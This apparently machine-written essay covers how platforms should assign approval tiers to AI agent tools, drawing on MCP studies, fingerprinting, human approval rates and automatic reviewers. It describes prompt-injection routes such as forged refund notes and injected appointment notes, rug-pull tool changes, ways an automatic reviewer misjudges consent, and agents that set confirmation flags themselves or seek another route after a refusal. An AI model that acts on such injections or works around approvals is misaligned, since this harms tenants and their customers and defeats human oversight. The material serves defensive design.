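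Open-source software asks for approval much less often. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced an ordinary MCP call through 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. By default, 32 of the 41 had no approval step, including all 16 kits. OpenAI's Agents SDK has none when it uses local MCP servers, so a developer who moves between two OpenAI products gets opposite defaults. Only Codex CLI used a tool's labels to decide whether to ask for approval. In 39 of the others, a destructive hint changed nothing because the program asked about every tool or about none.

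Some server developers assume that the application will ask the user to confirm an action. The developers of one server for mapping software left out a confirmation step of their own for that reason. MCP lets a server ask the user a question through the application, a feature called elicitation, but many applications don't support it. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that use elicitation to ask for confirmation by default. When the application can't relay the question, 30 of them run without confirmation, and another 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

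Requiring such a flag does not ensure that a person has approved the action. In one test, a user asked the model to delete a note on a server that required `confirm=true`. In 135 of 160 runs, the model included the flag in its first call, before the server had asked for it and without asking the user.

Yao and colleagues also estimated the effect of following MCP's defaults. They paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval unless a label marked the tool read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. Applications would also ask about harmless tools more often, in 82.6% of pairs instead of 32.5%. These figures are shares of tool and application pairs, not of users or calls. The 5.4% is also somewhat too low, because the method for finding destructive tools missed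 most of them. With the missed tools included, at least 10.6% of pairs across all 41 programs would still have no approval.

### GET requests that aren't harmless

By convention, a web client uses GET to fetch something and POST to send or change something. GPT Actions use this convention to set a tool's default risk tier, which the tool's schema can override with a field called `x-openai-isConsequential`. According to OpenAI, if the field is true, ChatGPT asks the user for approval before every call. If it is false, the user gets an "always allow" button and may never be asked again. If the field is missing, GET operations count as false and all others as true. Custom GPTs are about to disappear, but sorting tools by HTTP method is a tempting shortcut for any platform that calls tenants' endpoints.

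Servers don't have to follow the convention. If the bicycle shop's old software issues refunds through an address such as `/refund?order=4417&amount=60`, a GET request moves money, and a customer who once pressed "always allow" has approved all later refunds. The rule can also be too strict, because many services use POST for searches whose terms are too long for an address, and users then have to confirm each harmless search.

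A GET request that only reads can still disclose data, because its arguments usually go into the URL. If a lookup puts a patient's name and date of birth in the URL, both end up in the logs of every server and proxy that records the URL. The risk is greater if the model can choose the whole URL, as in OpenAI's example of the leaked email address.

The builder of the GPT sets the field, so the tool's author determines the tier and can put `false` on a payment. That may be acceptable for an internal tool, since the builder and the user work for the same company. On a shared platform, the HTTP method and the author's label should only suggest a tier, and somebody with authority over the money should confirm it.

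### Safe tools that become risky together

The clinic might put `lookup_appointment` in the run tier because it only reads data. Later the clinic adds `send_message`, which texts any number the model supplies. `lookup_appointment` hasn't changed, but a prompt injection in an appointment's note field can now lead the agent to read a patient's record and text it to a stranger.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. MCP's maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP server that read the calendar and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that each tool in such a chain is legitimate. A tier assigned to a single tool can't capture this risk, which depends on what else the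 agent can do in the same session.

A platform can instead let the tier depend on what has already happened in the session. Once an agent has read both private data and text from outsiders, the platform could move every tool that sends data from the "run" tier to the "ask" tier. To do this, it needs to know which tools read private data, which read text from outsiders, and which send data. MCP's `openWorldHint` may identify tools that reach outside, but no hint marks tools that read private data. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity. Their proposal was still a draft in April 2026, when MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to discuss such ideas.

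For the clinic, the session rule would trigger in nearly every conversation, since patients' messages are untrusted text and appointments are private data, so staff would have to approve each reminder. A better option would be to change the tool so that the model supplies only the appointment and ordinary code looks up the patient's number on file. An injected instruction could still cause an unwanted text, but the text would go to the patient concerned.

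OpenAI suggests splitting the work when a task needs both public and private sources. For example, to compare a company's announcement with internal customer records, a developer first makes a request in which the model can only search the web. The developer then puts the relevant facts into a second request, in which the model can only search the records. Those facts may still contain an injection, but the second request has no web tool that could send customer data out. This suits research tasks with clear stages better than conversations in which the agent must switch repeatedly between the two sources.

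### Tools that change after approval

A tool's tier is also no longer justified if the tool changes. *ETDI* (2025) describes a deliberate version of this, called a rug pull, in which a provider gets a harmless tool approved and then alters it. In its example, a wallpaper program keeps its name and version number but starts uploading financial documents. The paper attributes the problem to clients that don't recheck a tool's definition after approval or request approval again when it changes.

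A platform can close this gap by tying the tier to a fingerprint of the definition:

1. When a person sets the tier, the platform takes the tool's name, description, schemas and annotations, together with the server's address, and writes them in a standard form so that the order of the fields doesn't matter.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the result and stores it with the tier.
3. Whenever it fetches the server's tool list, it repeats the calculation before the model sees the definition.
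4. If the hash has changed, it withholds the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new versions side by side.

Asking before each call would be too late in step 4, because the description enters the model's context as soon as the platform loads the tool. Instructions hidden in the description can affect how the model uses other tools. The platform also can't rely on the server to announce changes, because the Model Context Protocol specification only recommends such notifications and a dishonest operator would not send one. The specification also lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions, so the platform should hash each tool separately instead of the whole list.

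The choice of fields to fingerprint matters a good deal. In jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project, a fingerprint of only what the approval dialog had displayed caught one of eight changes.

Even a complete fingerprint covers only the definition. *MCP-38* (2026) lists several ways in which a tool can turn bad, and most of them can leave the definition intact:

| Change after approval | Does the fingerprint change? |
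|---|---|
| A new description with hidden instructions | Yes |
| A new server address | Yes, but not if the old domain name starts pointing to another machine |
| New code behind the same definition | No |
| A compromised library on the server | No |
| Many small changes to the definition | Yes, although a reviewer may approve each one |

How much a fingerprint helps therefore depends on who runs the tool. The platform holds the clinic's uploaded program, so it can hash the code and its libraries as well. For `issue_refund`, it holds only the description the shop submitted. The shop can rewrite its server without editing that description, so the fingerprint stays the same and the platform doesn't detect the change. A third party's MCP server has the same weakness, and the tenant may not know the people who maintain it.

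*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to detect changes in a tool's behaviour. At approval, the software sends the tool a set of test inputs and stores the answers. Later it repeats a secret selection of those inputs and compares the results. The researchers also checked 59 tools from real MCP servers over eleven weeks, and seven began to respond differently with no change in version number. In an experiment where an agent used deliberately altered tools, the check cut the number of tasks with corrupted data from 15 to 9 out of 16.

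The method misses changes that no test input triggers, which is why two of the altered tools always passed. It also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while copying the data elsewhere. Testing `issue_refund` would pay out real money on every input unless the shop provides a test mode. Behavioural checks suit lookups, which are also the tools most likely to be in the run tier.

Tools change often, and most changes are probably honest. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the tools in the first versions of a set of MCP servers had changed by the latest version, and another 22.1% were gone. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive registry entries for 8,900 servers with more than one version. About half had changed their description, packages or address, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't store tool definitions,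 so a platform can't use it to check whether a tool has changed.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed an MCP registry for 89 days and found that rechecking only servers that have changed before, though less work, misses too many changes. It recommends tying approval to the content and also rechecking everything periodically. A platform can compare hashes for every tool because each comparison takes almost no computation. Manual review takes much longer, which is a reason to install fewer tools from each server. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting imports only the tools that a developer names.

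### Who may lower a tier

A platform that makes unconfigured tools wait has to define "configured". Under a strict definition, a tool is configured once a named person with the necessary authority has chosen a tier for that version of the tool with that credential. Until then, the tool stays in the ask tier. If registration alone is enough, the platform treats installation as trust, the habit that MCP's maintainers described.

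Anyone, including an automated monitor, should be able to raise a tool's tier, since the worst result is some delay. Lowering a tier should require authority over whatever the tool can damage. The bicycle shop's owner may let small refunds run without approval because the money is the shop's. Neither the customer in the chat nor the company behind a third-party server has that authority, and the company's label for its tool is only a claim. The model must not be able to lower a tier either, which rules out confirmation flags in the tool's arguments, since the model could set them itself. If a tool could affect other tenants, the platform should set a minimum tier that no tenant can lower.

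The evidence should cover what the tool can do, not just how it has behaved so far. For `lookup_appointment`, the clinic could show that the database account can only read, that the program cannot contact any other service, and that the agent has no tool for sending data to an address the model chooses. The account's read-only credentials are much stronger evidence than a read-only label, because the database enforces them.

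A history of approved calls is weaker evidence. If reviewers have approved 60 refunds in a row and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% (a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/60). At that rate, a shop that issues 40 refunds a day would issue two bad ones daily. The estimate also holds only if later calls resemble earlier ones, which stops being true once an attacker learns that nobody is reviewing them. OpenAI tells developers that they can skip approvals once they trust a server, but it doesn't say how much experience is enough.

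The platform should record each decision in a form that someone can check later. For the clinic, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and fingerprint | `lookup_appointment`, hash of code, libraries and definition |
| Change | Ask to run |
| Decided by | The clinics' owner, 5 December 2026 |
| Evidence | Read-only database account, no other network access, test results |
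| Other tools present | None that send data outside |
| Valid until | 5 June 2027, or any change to the above |

The last two rows cover the clinic's later addition of `send_message`. Adding that tool would cancel the earlier decision and return `lookup_appointment` to the ask tier until the owner had considered the two tools together.

In Claude Managed Agents, running sessions keep the configuration they started with, so a new policy applies only to later sessions. An operator who raises a tool's tier after discovering that it is unsafe must therefore also stop the sessions using it or revoke its credential.

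The platform also needs a record of each call, including the tier that applied and the reason the call ran. Anthropic's service attaches the result of the permission check to every call to its own tools and to MCP tools, and usually includes the policy that produced that result. OpenAI keeps the data sent to MCP servers for 30 days if the developer has turned storage on, and recommends that developers keep their own logs and review them periodically. Thirty days may be too short for the bicycle shop, whose accountant might not notice a series of odd refunds until the end of the quarter.

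## Should a new tool wait for human approval?

A tool that a tenant registered this morning has no such record, and the platform still has to decide what to do when a model first calls it. The cautious answer is to hold the call until a person approves it. The argument for this default has five premises:

1. The platform can't tell from a tool's definition what the tool does.
2. Some wrong calls can't be undone.
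3. A needless question costs less than a needless harm.
4. The person who gets the question can recognise a bad call.
5. Somebody will configure the tool soon, so the questions are temporary.

The claims about definitions and irreversible calls hold up well. The others depend on who answers the questions and how many they get.

### Fail-safe defaults

The principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. It is one of eight design principles for shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and they credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to detect, because a user with a legitimate need will complain if an administrator forgets to permit access, while nobody may notice if an administrator forgets to forbid it.

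Their default was to refuse access. Their glossary has a separate term, "prescript", for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives somebody a chance to judge whether access is needed. Requiring approval by default replaces the refusal with a prescript. This weakens the original argument, because a refusal is safe even if nobody is paying attention, and a prescript depends on the attention of the person who approves. A careless "yes" goes unnoticed, as a forgotten prohibition does, because the call succeeds and nobody complains.

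### What a definition doesn't reveal

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how much a model can learn from tool definitions. A Claude model read each tool's name, description and argument schema and sorted the tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete something. Yan then simulated rules that each forbade one kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The descriptions were not deliberately misleading, as a hostile server's could be. However, Yan included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate for typical tools may be lower.

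Even an accurate tool definition may not determine what a particular call will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs `make clean`. The command deletes temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because each project has its own file defining what `clean` does.

The platform can learn something from a tool's definition, so the premise is slightly too strong. It could use a classifier's guess to refuse a new tool that looks dangerous, but not to let one run without approval.

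In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls from limited context. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, so the share may be higher on a customer-service platform.

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a platform that handles 400 calls a second makes about 276,000 irreversible calls a day. If a person took 20 seconds to decide on each one, the platform would need 64 people reviewing calls at all times. It would need 8,000 if it asked for approval of every call.

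### The price of a question

Whether a question is worth asking depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that a call is harmful, H the size of the loss, d the chance that the approver catches a harmful call, and c the cost of asking. Asking pays when

p × H × d > c.

Suppose one call in a thousand is harmful and the average loss is $2,000. Answering a question takes 20 seconds of an employee's time at $36 an hour, so c is $0.20. An approver who catches half of the harmful calls saves an average of $1.00 per question, well above that cost, while one who catches 5% saves only $0.10. Asking breaks even when the approver catches 10% of harmful calls.

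For a new tool, the hardest quantity to estimate is p:

| Tool | p | H | Asking pays if the approver catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss, known error rate | 0.001 | $2,000 | More than 10% |
| Large loss, new tool that may be much worse | 0.02 | $2,000 | More than 0.5% |
| Small loss, known error rate | 0.001 | $60 | Never pays |
| Small loss, new tool that may be much worse | 0.02 | $60 | More than about 17% |

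A tenant would need about 3,000 calls, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that no more than one call in a thousand is harmful. At 40 refunds a day, the bicycle shop would take 75 days to make that many calls. The case for requiring human approval is therefore strongest when the tool is new, and it weakens as evidence of the tool's safety accumulates.

The formula leaves out the cost of wrong refusals. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), participants refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal costs the shop $2 in staff time and goodwill, a 10% refusal rate adds about $0.20 to each question, doubling its cost. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, so participants were probably more suspicious than a shop's staff would be.

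### How often people catch a bad call

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of calls if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than prompts.

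Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would run nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

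At these rates, with p × H = $2.00, the formula shows that a question saves $0.34 early in a session, $0.27 on average and $0.10 after 50 prompts. If asking costs $0.20, the same question about the same tool is worth asking early in a session but not after 50 prompts. Each unnecessary prompt about a harmless lookup also makes the approver slightly less likely to catch a bad refund later.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The stakes stayed the same within a session, so they can't explain the decline. But testers who click fastest may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic published the result while making automatic review its default, and it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

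People did much better in other studies. Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 45% of unsafe requests even with a plain prompt. In Yan's study, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, taking about 8 seconds per prompt. Bad requests were common in both studies, which probably kept people alert. On a real platform they may be one in a thousand, so Anthropic's figure seems the better guide. Yan's measure is also debatable because some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

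People are also poor judges of their own vigilance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects, but when the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The last group included six people, so this is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

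Some evidence does favor human oversight. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent avoided manipulative web pages better in 14 of 16 tasks. But they were watching the agent work rather than answering a stream of prompts, and they often succeeded by stopping the task altogether. A shop that stopped every doubtful refund would be safe from forged notes but would annoy many customers.

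### Does anyone configure the tool?

The drawbacks of asking are temporary only if somebody eventually makes a decision. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. This group blocked less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked.

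Other users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. This is another reason not to move a tool to the run tier based on its approval history alone.

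A platform can instead limit the waiting period. For example, after 20 calls or two weeks, it could show the tenant's owner what the tool has done and ask them to decide its tier. If the owner doesn't respond within another week, the platform could start refusing calls to the tool. Unlike a prompt that an employee clicks through, this deadline gives the owner a reason to decide.

### What the approver should see

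Hossain and colleagues' study also shows how much the approval screen matters. Each of their 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of four screens. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows how the agent made the file.

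| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| User's original instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final step only reorganised that information, and the study was too small to show whether this affected unsafe approvals. The longer decisions are worth the time for a tool that can lose $2,000. Moving from the short description to the full log raises the catch rate by 22.5 percentage points, which saves another $0.45 per question and costs about $0.22 in staff time.

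Products often show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production consist of a raw command on a single line. For the 900-euro refund, a useful screen would contain:

| Item | What the shop's employee sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Refund 900 euros on order 4417 |
| Destination | The shop's refund server, then the card that paid for the order |
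| Tenant | The bicycle shop |
| Reversibility | The shop can't take the money back |
| Source of the amount | Text in the customer's message |
| Order record | The customer paid 480 euros |

The last two rows show that the note is forged. Ordinary code on the platform should fill in the whole screen from the platform's records and the shop's. If the model wrote the summary, it might rely on the forged note and describe the call as "the refund that the manager approved".

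An approval should cover only the arguments shown on the screen. If the amount or order number changes afterwards, the platform has to ask again. A refusal should cover more than the exact call, because agents often look for another way to reach the same result. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. If an employee refuses the 900-euro refund, the platform should also hold any further refund on order 4417.

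### Who answers, and what happens at night

The shop's staff should decide on refunds, since they have authority over the money and can check the facts. The platform's employees don't know whether the wheel arrived bent, and they shouldn't be reading the clinic's patient records. For very large refunds, the shop could require two people to agree. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this principle, which they call "separation of privilege", and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open.

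At two in the morning, nobody at the shop is awake. The platform could handle a refund request like this:

1. It stores the call with its arguments, tenant and idempotency key, and frees the worker.
2. It notifies the shop's staff, and the agent tells the customer to expect an answer by ten o'clock.
3. If an employee approves in time, the platform checks that the tool and the order haven't changed, and then sends the call once.
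4. If nobody has answered by ten, the platform refuses the call, and the agent tells the customer that no refund has taken place.

The expiry matters because an old approval request may be out of date. For example, a customer might phone and receive the refund from an employee, who then finds the agent's request and approves a second refund. A company that builds on Claude Managed Agents has to add the expiry itself, because a session that pauses for approval waits indefinitely. Anthropic's service can notify the company's software when the session pauses.

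In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci argues that "deny access" may no longer be a sufficient rule for systems such as cars and planes, where blocking an action can be dangerous. The clinic could have the same problem with a tool that passes urgent messages to the nurse on call. Holding a message until morning could do far more harm than waking the nurse unnecessarily. The clinic should have to choose a tier for such a tool before the agent goes live, and the agent needs a fallback, such as giving the patient an emergency number.

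### Refusal, trials and spending caps

Since people miss so many bad calls, a platform should also consider measures that don't rely on the catch rate:

| Measure | What it does | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse until configured | Prevents all harm from the tool | The tenant needs the tool today |
| Read-only trial | Prevents changes while the tenant learns how the agent uses the tool | Reading can itself leak data |
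| Trial run in a sandbox | Shows the effects before they become permanent | The call affects an outside system |
| Spending cap | Limits the total loss | One wrong call is already serious |
| Automatic review | Checks every call without tiring | The reviewer lacks the facts it needs |

Refusal makes sense when a tool could do great damage or no qualified approver is available. It also restores the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, because a tenant whose tool doesn't work will soon notice and configure it.

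In a read-only trial, the bicycle shop's agent could look up orders and draft refunds, and an employee would issue them in the shop's own software. The shop could then estimate p by comparing the drafts with what the employee paid, before the agent can move any money.

Wu and colleagues built a system that gives an agent's commands a trial run. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the proposed command with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. A second model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the snapshot. In a test where tools concealed harmful behaviour, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with this system, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. The system blocked 1.0% of harmless versions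 of the same tasks.

A trial run could work for the clinic's uploaded program if it used a copy of the database, but it can't work for `issue_refund` because restoring a platform snapshot doesn't bring money back from a customer's bank.

A spending cap suits refunds better. The shop might let refunds of 50 euros or less run without approval, up to a total of 200 euros a day. Without the daily limit, an attacker could split 900 euros into 18 refunds of 50. The code that enforces the cap must also count calls that are still running or have timed out. Caps work less well for patient records. The clinic can limit how many records an agent reads in an hour, but even one leaked record is serious.

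### Automatic review

In automatic review, a second model decides whether each call may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that uses a fast check to flag suspicious calls, then a slower check to reason about the flagged ones. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. It doesn't read tool results either, because they may contain injected instructions.

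In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Having a tester also check what the reviewer let through would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

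The reviewer did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This is worrying for refunds, where the call is dangerous only if nobody with authority agreed to it. A reviewer that receives a request for 900 euros and a forged note from the manager cannot detect the forgery. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

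The `auto` policy in Claude Managed Agents works in a similar way. The server considers the tool, its input, the agent's earlier calls and what the developer has asked for, and then does one of three things:

- If it judges the call safe, the call runs.
- If it judges the call high-risk, it denies the call, and the developer's application can't override the denial. The session continues, and the agent learns that it lacked permission.
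- If it can't decide, the session pauses until the developer's application approves or refuses the call.

The policy has a serious weakness on a shared platform. Anthropic's server treats the user messages a developer sends as the developer's own intent, which can lead it to allow a call it would otherwise deny. A customer-service platform sends its customers' messages this way, so if a customer pastes the forged note into the chat, the server treats the note as the intent of the company that built the platform.

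Anthropic warns developers about this and tells them to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let the end user run without review. The server doesn't infer intent from tool results or web pages, so an instruction hidden in a patient's record doesn't count as intent. For the clinic, `auto` therefore protects better against text in its records than against text from the patient in the chat.

### The case for "always allow"

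Many developers reasonably want fewer confirmation prompts. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a ChatGPT user complains that confirming every call makes MCP connectors impractical for continuous work such as database queries. The user wants to keep confirmation as the default but let developers mark their own connectors as "always allow". Another user objects that ChatGPT asks for confirmation even when a tool only runs queries and the server labels it read-only.

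This request is reasonable because these developers know what their own tools do and would bear most of the loss themselves. A query that changes nothing may also have a very small p × H, in which case, under the formula, no prompt is needed. Granting the request could even improve safety, because people who see fewer pointless prompts should have more attention for the important ones.

People who stop approving each call may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to intervening when something looked wrong. But this works only if somebody is watching, and nobody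 at the bicycle shop watches its customer chats as they happen.

"Always allow" also usually covers more than the person had in mind. Many Claude Code users, for example, have permanently allowed commands that start Python, and a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic's auto mode ignores such rules for this reason. Saltzer and Schroeder were already sceptical of systems that remember the result of an authority check, because the authority may change afterwards.

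A platform can offer a narrower version. The bicycle shop's owner might allow all refunds within the spending cap. Like the clinic's recorded decision on `lookup_appointment`, that permission would lapse after a few months or when the tool changes. The platform should also show owners what they have allowed and let them withdraw permission at any time.
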